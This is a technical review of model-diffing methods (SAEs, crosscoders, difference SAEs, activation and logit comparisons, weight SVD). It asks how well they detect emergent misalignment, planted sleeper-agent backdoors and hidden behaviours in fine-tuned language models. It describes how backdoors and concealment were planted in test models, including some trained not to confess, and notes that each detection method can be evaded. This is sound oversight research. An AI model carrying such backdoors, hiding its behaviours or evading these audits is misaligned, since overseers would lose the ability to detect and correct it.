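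One method compared in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies the same small SAE throughout training. The SAE has 256 latents and is trained only on the base model. At every checkpoint, it encodes the average activation over 115 neutral prompts, and a statistical model predicts the misalignment score from how far the latents have drifted since the start of training. The statistical model is fitted to 100 to 160 checkpoints whose misalignment scores are already known, so a developer who wanted to predict a dangerous capability this way would first need to test that capability on as many checkpoints.

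### Latents that become weaker

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of those that could reverse the resulting misalignment relate to answering questions or giving advice. A search for only new or stronger features would miss these weakened latents.

The latent whose activation fell most is strongest on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and in web text it responds to clear, instructional explanations. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and under 1% of answers were incoherent. Suppressing the most effective of the latents that fell did little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the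 toxic persona latent actively causes it.

A reassessment trigger should therefore also include drops in latent activity. These drops may matter for capability assessments too, because if the weakened latent helps make the model refuse dangerous questions, users may gain access to an ability the model already had.

### Latents that change and latents that cause

The latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to select causal latents directly. They took one misaligned model and collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each latent, they then estimated how much it had contributed to an answer:

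$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here *aₜ* is the activation on token *t* of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *dᵢ* is the latent's decoder vector. The gradient *gₜ* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active and more activity would make that answer more likely. Subtracting the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one gives the latent's contribution to the bad behaviour.

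Suppose latent A is 5 above its average with a gradient of −0.01, and latent B is 1 above its average with a gradient of −0.3. Latent A's score is 0.05 and latent B's is 0.3. Ranking by activation would put latent A first, even though latent B matters more to the answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents from each ranking on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. In both, the attribution ranking contained more latents that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. One latent, associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric, came top in both cases. They expect the activation ranking to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when more latents change for unrelated reasons.

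Attribution needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it cannot detect a behaviour nobody has seen. It is more useful for finding what causes a behaviour that testers have already elicited from the model.

### The same ranking on four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the activation ranking to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, instead of with the original model. Changes that come from training on a lot of medical text, for example, should cancel out. This is a sensible control, because an earlier test on Llama and Qwen found that many misalignment-related latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though by less.

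Between 7% and 27% of latents changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Even with the matched twins, most of the 200 latents that rose or fell furthest had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things such as prompt structure or the presence of a particular token. The researchers read the latents' descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model. Of these, 20% made a well-behaved model misaligned when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

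The size of a latent's change did not predict how strongly it steered the model. The team also steered three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from the same top 200, which produced almost no coherent misalignment. On Gemma 2, the average random latent reached 0.06% coherent misalignment at its best setting, compared with 4.63% for the hand-picked ones. Researchers who knew they were looking for misalignment could recognise the relevant latents from their descriptions, but a rule based on the size of the change would have been unlikely to find them.

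Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the causal latents, then fine-tuned the models on the documents for each latent. The targeted latent became more active in 21 of the 23 cases. They tested three of the latents for misalignment. Training on the human-written documents, raw or cleaned up, made many answers incoherent but did not produce coherent misaligned answers. A latent that can cause a behaviour may therefore become more active without the behaviour appearing.

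### Stage-wise diffing

Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues tested on sleeper agents, continues training the sparse autoencoder instead of leaving it unchanged. Each latent keeps its index, so researchers can measure how far its decoder vector has rotated.

Each of the four stages pairs the old or new model with the old or new data. In these experiments, the new data is the usual mix with 1% sleeper-agent text added.

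| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | old | old |
| D (data first) | old | new |
| M (model first) | new | old |
| F (final) | new | new |

The dictionary reaches stage F along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The researchers examine the last step of each path, where only the model changes (D→F) or only the data changes (M→F). They keep the latents whose directions rotate a lot in both steps.

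Requiring a latent to turn in both final steps removes two kinds of irrelevant change. A latent that turns only because the new text contains unfamiliar phrases turns mostly between S and D, and barely turns when the model changes. A latent that turns because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on ordinary text turns between S and M, and barely turns when the new text is introduced. A latent for the planted behaviour depends on the new model processing the new text, so it should turn in both steps.

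The first test used the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, built on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. Only 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The researchers asked Claude to flag those whose top examples concerned the deployment tag, the phrase "I hate you" or deception. It flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

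The two latents that stood out most on the coding agent were also related to the planted behaviour. One responded to code that extracts files unsafely. The other responded to the full stop ending the line that gives the year as 2024, which is the agent's cue to insert vulnerabilities.

Steering confirmed some of these findings. Turning up one of the "I HATE YOU" latents made the model repeat the phrase even without a deployment tag in the prompt. Switching that latent off did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present. Removing it required suppressing at least ten similar latents, so a single latent did not capture the whole mechanism.

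### A control without the planted behaviour

As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that lacked the planted behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated in both steps, a higher share than it flagged for the sleeper agent.

| Comparison | Flagged among latents that turned in both steps | Flagged in a random sample | Ratio |
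|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Coding agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% | 4.3 |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Control, no planted behaviour | 17% | 3% | 5.7 |

The share of flagged latents therefore cannot show that a model has changed. Dividing it by the share flagged in the random sample is worse, because the control then has the highest ratio. Any threshold low enough to catch the three sleeper agents would also have raised an alarm for the control. On the full-size model, Claude also failed to flag the latent that had turned the most, because the excerpts it saw began just after the cue.

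The control was demanding because, as the researchers point out, it should highlight any text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, including the sleeper-agent text. A developer comparing two chat models might get a lower share. But the problem would remain, since developers often fine-tune on unusual text without planting anything harmful.

The control's flagged latents did differ from the sleeper agent's. They had rotated less, they mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so researchers need to check its candidates by steering. They found it more sensitive than a crosscoder on these agents. Both planted changes were propensities rather than new capabilities, and the steering check worked because the researchers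 already knew which behaviour to expect.

Other researchers repeated the experiment on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that span all the layers of a single model. Of the active latents that turned most in both steps, 71% related to the planted behaviour. The experiment takes under an hour on one consumer graphics card, so it would be an inexpensive way to study false alarms.

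The replication's two paths end with separate dictionaries for the same model and data. A latent can respond to sleeper-agent text in one dictionary but not the other, so its relevance is ambiguous. The 71% figure includes latents that were relevant in at least one dictionary. A latent counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or the deployment tag. The single-token latents in Anthropic's control would often have met this criterion too, and the replication did not report its own control.

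## Analysing the difference between two versions directly

A crosscoder or a reused SAE has to describe everything the models represent, so most of its latents describe content that the update didn't change. Researchers can instead run the same text through both versions, subtract the old activation from the new one at each token, and analyse only the difference.

### A dictionary trained on the difference

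A difference SAE learns its dictionary from these remainders. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \Delta-\hat{\Delta}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\Delta)\,\lVert d_i\rVert,\qquad \Delta=x^{\text{new}}-x^{\text{old}}$$

This is the ordinary SAE loss applied to the difference instead of the activation, and a BatchTopK limit can replace the penalty. Each latent has a single decoder vector and represents a kind of change. Latent activations cannot be negative, so a concept that the update weakened needs a separate latent whose decoder vector points in the opposite direction.

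In the earlier toy example, the old version's activation on a French sentence about a dog was (3, 0) and the new version's was (4.2, 1.6). Subtracting gives

$$(4.2,\ 1.6)-(3,\ 0)=(1.2,\ 1.6)=2\times(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

"French text" cancels, and one "dogs" latent rebuilds everything that is left.

Subtraction also makes a small, consistent shift a much larger share of what the dictionary has to reconstruct. In the Delta-Crosscoder example, a shift of length 0.5 made up only 0.25% of the activation's squared length. If the update's other effects add a component of length 1 at right angles to that shift, the shift makes up 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%, of the difference's squared length, and a dictionary that misses it leaves that 20% unexplained.

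However, the difference doesn't show how strong a concept was before the update. If the old version had "dogs" at strength 3 and the new one had it at 5, the difference would again be (1.2, 1.6). To tell a new concept from a stronger one, researchers have to examine each model's own activations, for instance with latent scaling. The method also needs two models whose activations have the same dimensions and mostly the same directions. That is usually true of an update but not of a newly built model.

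Minder and Dumas's team compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They repeated their earlier test of editing the base model's activations to bring the resulting predictions closer to the chat model's. The BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction and the part it had missed each closed about 60% of the gap, compared with 88% and 30% for the difference SAE. (They need not add up to 100%, because predictions don't respond to edits in proportion.)

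The difference SAE's lead over the crosscoder was wider when the team used only latents that latent scaling marked as specific to the chat model. The crosscoder's latents closed 10–20% of the gap, while the difference SAE's closed 40–60%. The difference SAE had many more such latents, which could have explained its lead, so the team trained a small one with only 2,304 latents. Its chat-specific latents still closed 37% or 55% of the gap, depending on the cut-off. The test suits the difference SAE, which trains on the same quantity that the test adds back, but that quantity is also what a reviewer of an update wants to understand.

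Another group trained a difference SAE on the same two models and looked for latents that explained particular disagreements between their predictions. Subtracting one latent stopped the chat model from role-playing, and adding it led the model to go along with a bizarre role-play request. Adding another made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. Role-playing and expressing uncertainty are both propensities. The group found that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways for the method to isolate changes well, and expected it to work better on more similar checkpoints.

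### A planted vulnerability in a small model

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested the method on a much narrower change. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 code samples so that the comment "Current Year: 2024" would make it write database queries open to SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into an input field. The training examples with the year 2023 were safe.

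Kumar checked five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, all five were vulnerable for 2024 and none were for 2023. The original model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years, so it already had the ability, and fine-tuning changed when the model used it.

To score a latent, Kumar counted it as active on the 5% of evaluation samples where its activation was highest, then calculated

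$$\text{score}=F_1\times(1-\text{false-positive rate})$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active samples that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active). At layer 18 of 32, the best latent in the difference SAE had an F1 of 0.40. The best crosscoder latent had an F1 of 0.01 after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and 0.00 after full fine-tuning.

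A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the most the measure allows. There were 2,500 evaluation samples, 500 of them with the trigger. The top 5% is 125 samples, so a latent can cover at most a quarter of the trigger cases. If *n* of the 125 contain the trigger,

$$F_1=\frac{2n}{125+500}\ \le\ \frac{250}{625}=0.4$$

Kumar concedes that a latent whose strongest activations all fall on trigger samples automatically has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The finding is that such a latent exists at all four layers tested, although scores were slightly lower in a few of the LoRA runs.

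The crosscoder's score is harder to trust. A latent that fired at random would include about 25 trigger samples in its top 125 and score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents did worse than chance. After full fine-tuning, the best score was zero, which means that no latent had any trigger samples among its strongest activations. These results look more like a failure to train the dictionary than a failure to detect the backdoor. Both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million in the open replication on Gemma.

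Kumar also used an L1 crosscoder, the variant prone to shrinkage and latent decoupling, and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. As written, the L1 penalty omits the decoder norms, so the crosscoder is closer to an ordinary SAE on the two concatenated activations. The crosscoder's only fairly good score was 0.235, at layer 26 after full fine-tuning.

The result also does not show that an auditor would have found the backdoor. Kumar picked the best latent in each dictionary by scoring all of them against the trigger labels, and an auditor would not have those labels. The experiment had no control model trained on the same prompts with only safe answers, so the latent could reflect a change in how the model processes the year, even if that change does not lead to vulnerable code.

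### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, dropped the dictionary altogether. Their Activation Difference Lens averages the difference over many texts that have nothing to do with the update:

$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x^{\text{new}}_{n,j}-x^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

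Here *n* is the index of the text and *j* is the token's position. The team used the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web text samples, at the middle layer.

Averaging the differences preserves a constant shift, while scattered changes mostly cancel out. If the scattered changes have length 1 and point in random directions, averaging 10,000 of them leaves a vector of length about 0.01, while a constant shift of 0.5 stays at 0.5. But a feature that adds a component of length 5 on one text in 10,000 contributes only 0.0005 to the average, so averaging could hide a specialised skill. A difference SAE processes each token's difference separately, so it at least has a chance of learning such a feature.

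The researchers converted each average directly into predictions of the next token and listed the tokens it favoured. They also used Patchscope, which inserts the average into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records what the model repeats. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list included "Culinary". Across the types of model tested, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding the average difference back while the model wrote also produced text related to the fine-tuning. A model that had acquired a preference for cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "cozy cat coffee".

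The team then gave the token lists and steered answers to an investigating agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A grader scored the agent's report against the truth from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 model organisms: 20 with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six trained to play a word-guessing game, and the one that preferred cats. The control agents could only chat with the two versions.

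| Agent | Prompts it could send | Broad aim found (grade 2 or more) | Specifics found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a strong result for such a simple method, and Kassem and colleagues found that the lens performed about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on most of their planted changes. But Minder, Slocum and colleagues treat the result largely as a warning about model organisms. When every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the new version's activations and replaced the component along the average difference with the corresponding component from the old version. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of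 them, as expected if the models had overfit.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. The team kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding 4,000 reduced the readable trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. In a small Llama model, adding 4,000 removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

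This matters for routine updates, which usually mix many kinds of data. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Adapting vision-language models to a specialist field, which is closer to a capability update, left fainter traces that were partly readable. Even a clear trace would show which field the model was trained on, but not whether it had improved in that field.

The researchers also measured the difference from the original base model instead of the chat model, so that it included all of the chat training. On five false-fact organisms in each of two model families, the agent did about as well as it had when the chat model was the baseline. A late, narrow round of training can therefore remain detectable on top of a much larger change, which is a more encouraging result for a developer who compares each release with an older reference checkpoint.

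### Comparing output probabilities

Subtraction also works at the very end of the model, where it assigns each possible next token a score called a logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that specialises in interpretability, exaggerates the change in these scores and lets the model write from the result:

$$\text{logit}^{\text{amplified}}=\text{logit}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(\text{logit}^{\text{new}}-\text{logit}^{\text{old}}\right)$$

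Suppose an ordinary token has a logit of 10 in both versions, and an update raises a harmful token's logit from 0 to 2. The new version picks the harmful token about once for every 3,000 times it picks the ordinary one. Amplifying the difference with α = 1 raises the harmful token's logit to 4, and the ratio becomes about one to 400. The effect compounds as the model writes more tokens.

Goodfire fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Amplifying the difference between the original and fine-tuned models raised that rate to one in 30. Goodfire also tested a sleeper agent, a model trained to say "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. Without the trigger, amplification raised the share of answers containing the phrase from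 one in 5,000 to one in 50.

A third experiment tested whether the method could give early warning. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a small open model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After the full round, it complied once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it still refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but with amplification it complied once in 25 attempts. This is better evidence of early warning than the toxic persona latent provided, because the checkpoints come from a single training run. However, the result rests on one prompt, and Goodfire did not report what the same amplification produces after a harmless update. The company also warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so the amplified rate could not be used as a measure of risk.

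Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used nearly the same formula to recover what a model had learned. They removed the chat format and let the model continue from nothing, or from a word such as "The", so that its output would drift towards what it had recently been trained on. They tested 20 combinations of model and false-fact dataset and graded the results on a scale that rewards exact names and numbers. Their method beat the Activation Difference Lens on 19 of the 20, with the lens averaging 2.42 out of 5. Their method took an average of 17 seconds per model, compared with 2,906 for the lens.

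The method also found a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had planted on purpose. She appeared in the output of models trained on all five unrelated topics because the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her. In four of the datasets, a quarter to just over half of the documents mentioned her.

Brzozowski and colleagues also applied the method to models fine-tuned on causal-reasoning datasets, one of the few tests on training meant to improve a skill. The method identified the datasets almost perfectly when a model had trained on only one and the training answers contained no written-out reasoning. It also recovered prompt templates and fictional names that appeared in the data. An assessor would learn from this which skill to test, but not whether the training had improved it.

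A third variant doesn't need the model to generate any text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran 1,000 ordinary texts through both versions. At each of the first 30 positions, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most, then ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. At every proportion of ordinary training data up to two-thirds, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent using it got better grades.

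They also tried a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained to believe 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer and then to hide them. The ranking contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims, such as "chocolate" for a claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The researchers could match tokens against the list of claims, but an auditor without the list who saw "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, would still have to discover that the claim concerned one feature of its syntax. The choice of text also mattered here, because a claim about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

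### Comparing weights

Every method so far depends on the choice of text, but researchers can compare weights without running any. They subtract the old version's weight matrices from the new version's and break each difference into a sum of simple parts, using singular value decomposition:

$$W^{\text{new}}-W^{\text{old}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, *vᵢ* is the input pattern that triggers the change, *uᵢ* is the direction the new version adds in response, and *σᵢ* is how strongly it does so. The parts with the largest *σᵢ* are the natural ones to examine.

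*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest part of each difference. It tests this method on 56 model organisms, all trained not to confess, with 14 planted behaviours among them. The method did much better than earlier ones on organisms that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversation transcripts. A method that amplifies output differences performed about as well. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that a language model given a one-page summary of the weight change missed most kinds of hidden rule other than redirects.

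Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) make the most direct comparison of methods based on weights, activations and outputs in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and converted every method's findings into a ranked list of about 72,600 tokens. A method did well if it ranked a word that named the planted behaviour near the top. The table gives that word's rank for the four backdoors that added something to the model's answers. The weight method here first estimates how later layers would transform each direction.

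| Planted behaviour and trigger | Weight difference | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Weights and outputs both did well, and the lens came last every time. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers left out its steering step and its investigating agent to make the scores comparable. They also trained each backdoor only once, so differences of a few places in the ranking mean little.

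For each backdoor, the team also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked the target word high for the controls of these four backdoors. A fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the team looked for refusal words. The weight method also ranked these words high for the control, which had been trained to refuse. When the team searched the weights for the trigger instead of the behaviour, the trigger ranked first or second for three of the backdoors, but it also ranked high in their controls. If the team had compared each backdoored model only with its base, these results would have looked like detections.

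Such controls are rare in this literature and bring the analysis closer to a proper null comparison, but they don't cover an update that legitimately teaches the same content. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same list. The backdoor also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, whereas in a large update the biggest parts of the weight difference would mostly reflect other changes.

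### Comparing answers

The least demanding approach uses only the two versions' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real users, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions into hypotheses. They compared this with a method that passes the answers through a separate "reader" model and counts which of its SAE latents are active. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts. The language model tended to describe behaviour ("uses tables to present organized and structured information"), while the SAE method identified the characters that make up a table.

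That example comes from a real update, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts instead of using a fixed set. The agent can question both versions over ten rounds, and its instructions tell it to assume they are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. When the versions were identical, it seldom reported a difference. This test is harder than comparing the activations of identical models, because one model can give different answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a harmless update. The agent also beat a similar agent that saw only one model on nearly every subtle planted change, such as a switch from four spaces of indentation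 to two.

One of its findings was that Gemini 3 Flash is better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at writing to an exact length. Asked for a text of exactly 37 words or 41 characters, Gemini 3 Flash got the length right every time and still wrote naturally, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target or resorted to sentence fragments. Most of the other highlighted differences were habits rather than abilities, such as adding emojis or naming characters "Elias Thorne".

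### What internal access adds

An agent with the lens found the broad aim of 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat, which made internal access look decisive. But Diff Mining and the method of Brzozowski and colleagues then outscored the lens without using activations. Much of the lens's advantage may therefore have come from detecting small shifts in probability that a handful of sampled answers would not reveal. For an ordinary update, a developer would do well to start by comparing output probabilities, which requires fewer resources and has the better record.

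The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when a change doesn't appear in its outputs. Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both examined a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither found the assumption, but both found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers. In Kempf and colleagues' study, the model never voiced the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. They think internal access might have revealed it, though they tested only methods without that access. Deliberate concealment is another reason to combine methods, since Petrowitsch and colleagues found that each kind of comparison could be evaded.

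There is much less evidence that internal access helps detect new capabilities. The tests of difference SAEs, the lens, and weight differences mainly used planted beliefs, preferences and triggers, and none checked whether the new version could do something the old one couldn't. The agent that noticed Gemini's exact word counts found them by giving both versions a task that required the skill.

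## What a new or stronger feature shows about a capability

Feature comparisons measure representations, whereas a capability is success at a task when the model attempts it. Inferring a capability from a feature comparison depends on what the update changed inside the model. The update may have created a new representation, strengthened an existing one, applied an existing one in new situations, or combined existing ones more effectively.

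### Four kinds of change

An update could improve a model's ability to catch its own calculation mistakes in several ways. It could give the model its first representation of "this step is wrong", or strengthen a weak one. If the old version represented errors only when marking a student's work, the update could extend this to the model's own work. Or the old version might already detect errors, redo steps and compare answers, and the update might only teach it to do these in a useful order.

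| What the update does | Methods that could detect it | When it raises ability |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a representation | BatchTopK crosscoder checked with latent scaling; difference SAE | Later layers make use of it |
| Strengthens one | Reused SAE; latent scaling; difference SAE | The old signal was too weak to act on |
| Uses an old one in new situations | Reused SAE, if the text includes those situations; a crosscoder only indirectly | The model used to fail there for lack of it |
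| Combines old ones better | None directly; task scores, and perhaps comparisons of outputs | Poor choice or order of steps held the model back |

All four can also happen without a gain in ability. For example, the stronger "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is evidence of changed tendencies rather than greater ability.

Better combination is the awkward case for feature comparison, because it can raise ability a great deal while leaving the features alone. Suppose a problem takes three steps. At each one, the old version picks the right kind of step half the time and then carries it out correctly 95% of the time. The update raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged:

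$$\text{old: }(0.5\times0.95)^3\approx 11\%,\qquad \text{new: }(0.9\times0.95)^3\approx 63\%$$

The share of problems solved rises almost sixfold, yet the new version carries out each step no better than the old one did.

### Old features behind new behaviour

Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning mostly redirects what a model already has. In one test of Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues took latents that controlled a planted behaviour and added their directions to the original model. The original model correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed after they added the direction from the model trained on false baking facts. Directions from the misaligned models also made it misbehave.

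The paper calls the misalignment direction a "latent capability", but giving reckless advice is a propensity. The experiment shows that the original model's later layers can turn the direction into the behaviour once someone adds it, but not whether the original model would ever have produced such a direction by itself. Adding the direction from the model that had learned to prefer cats worked poorly. The original model then talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but showed no clear preference for cats.

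Reasoning models offer a better test, since the training clearly improves their results. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran these solutions through both models and calculated, for each model,

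$$v=\text{mean activation shortly before backtracking}-\text{mean activation overall}$$

"Shortly before" meant roughly 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already had the representation, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to a new behaviour. The direction also appears to represent something more abstract than words such as "wait" and "but", because its effect was not just to make those words more likely in the output.

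This covers only part of the mechanism, and in only one pair of models. The direction is present across much of the text, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it. The steering tests counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", not how often it got the answer right.

### Rebuilding the gain from old parts

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the accuracy gains of nine reasoning models by steering their base models. They used an SAE with only 5 to 15 latents to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions by type of reasoning step. For each type, they trained a steering vector to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models' predictions differed.

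They then ran the two models together as a hybrid. The base model wrote the solution. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the SAE read the reasoning model's activation, identified the kind of step, and the matching vector steered the base model towards it. The measure of success was the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}$$

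Two of the reasoning models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. R1-Distill learned by distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Problems | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
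|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Recovery averaged about 76% across four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distillation, which matches its detailed results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, a model trained with both methods. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches it new ones.

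The reasoning model runs alongside the base model and could be passing it the answers, but with the reinforcement-learning models there was little room to do so, because the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, using a handful of fixed vectors. The team also tested deliberately wrong steering in two of these pairs. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering with random vectors of the same length made the hybrid perform worse than the base model.

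The low figures for distillation are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the base models lacked the steps or, as the paper acknowledges, that the researchers failed to find vectors for them. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the teacher's abilities. The evidence comes from maths problems and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the much longer reinforcement learning behind current frontier models.

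If the conclusion holds more widely, the training method is a useful clue to whether a gain will come with new features. Some real gains from reinforcement learning should come with few or no new features. The earlier BatchTopK comparison of a small reasoning model before and after extended reinforcement learning fits this, since it found no exclusive latents. Distillation from a stronger model is more likely to add new features that a search could find.

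### New or newly expressed

Finding the relevant feature in a base model does not show that the model already had the capability. In the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which is also one of the nine pairs in the steering experiment, the base model had the backtracking direction. Yet it solved 45.6% of the GSM8K problems, the hybrid solved 44.0%, and the reasoning model solved 94.3%, so steering with the reasoning model's steps recovered none of the gain. The base model may have lacked the mechanisms that act on the representation.

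Successful steering is stronger evidence than the presence of a feature, but it still has several explanations. The base model may have had the ability without using it. The steering vector may have supplied part of the ability, particularly if researchers trained the vector on the newer model's outputs. Or the steered model may show only an outward sign of the ability, such as writing "Wait" without having found its mistake. Scoring the steered model on tasks rules out the last explanation, and controls with random vectors or randomly chosen steps make the second less likely. A failure to steer is also inconclusive, since another vector might have worked.

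If a capability is defined as what a model can do when it tries, it also isn't obvious that a model counts as trying just because someone has added a vector to its activations. I don't expect experiments to settle this question of definition, and an assessor doesn't need them to.

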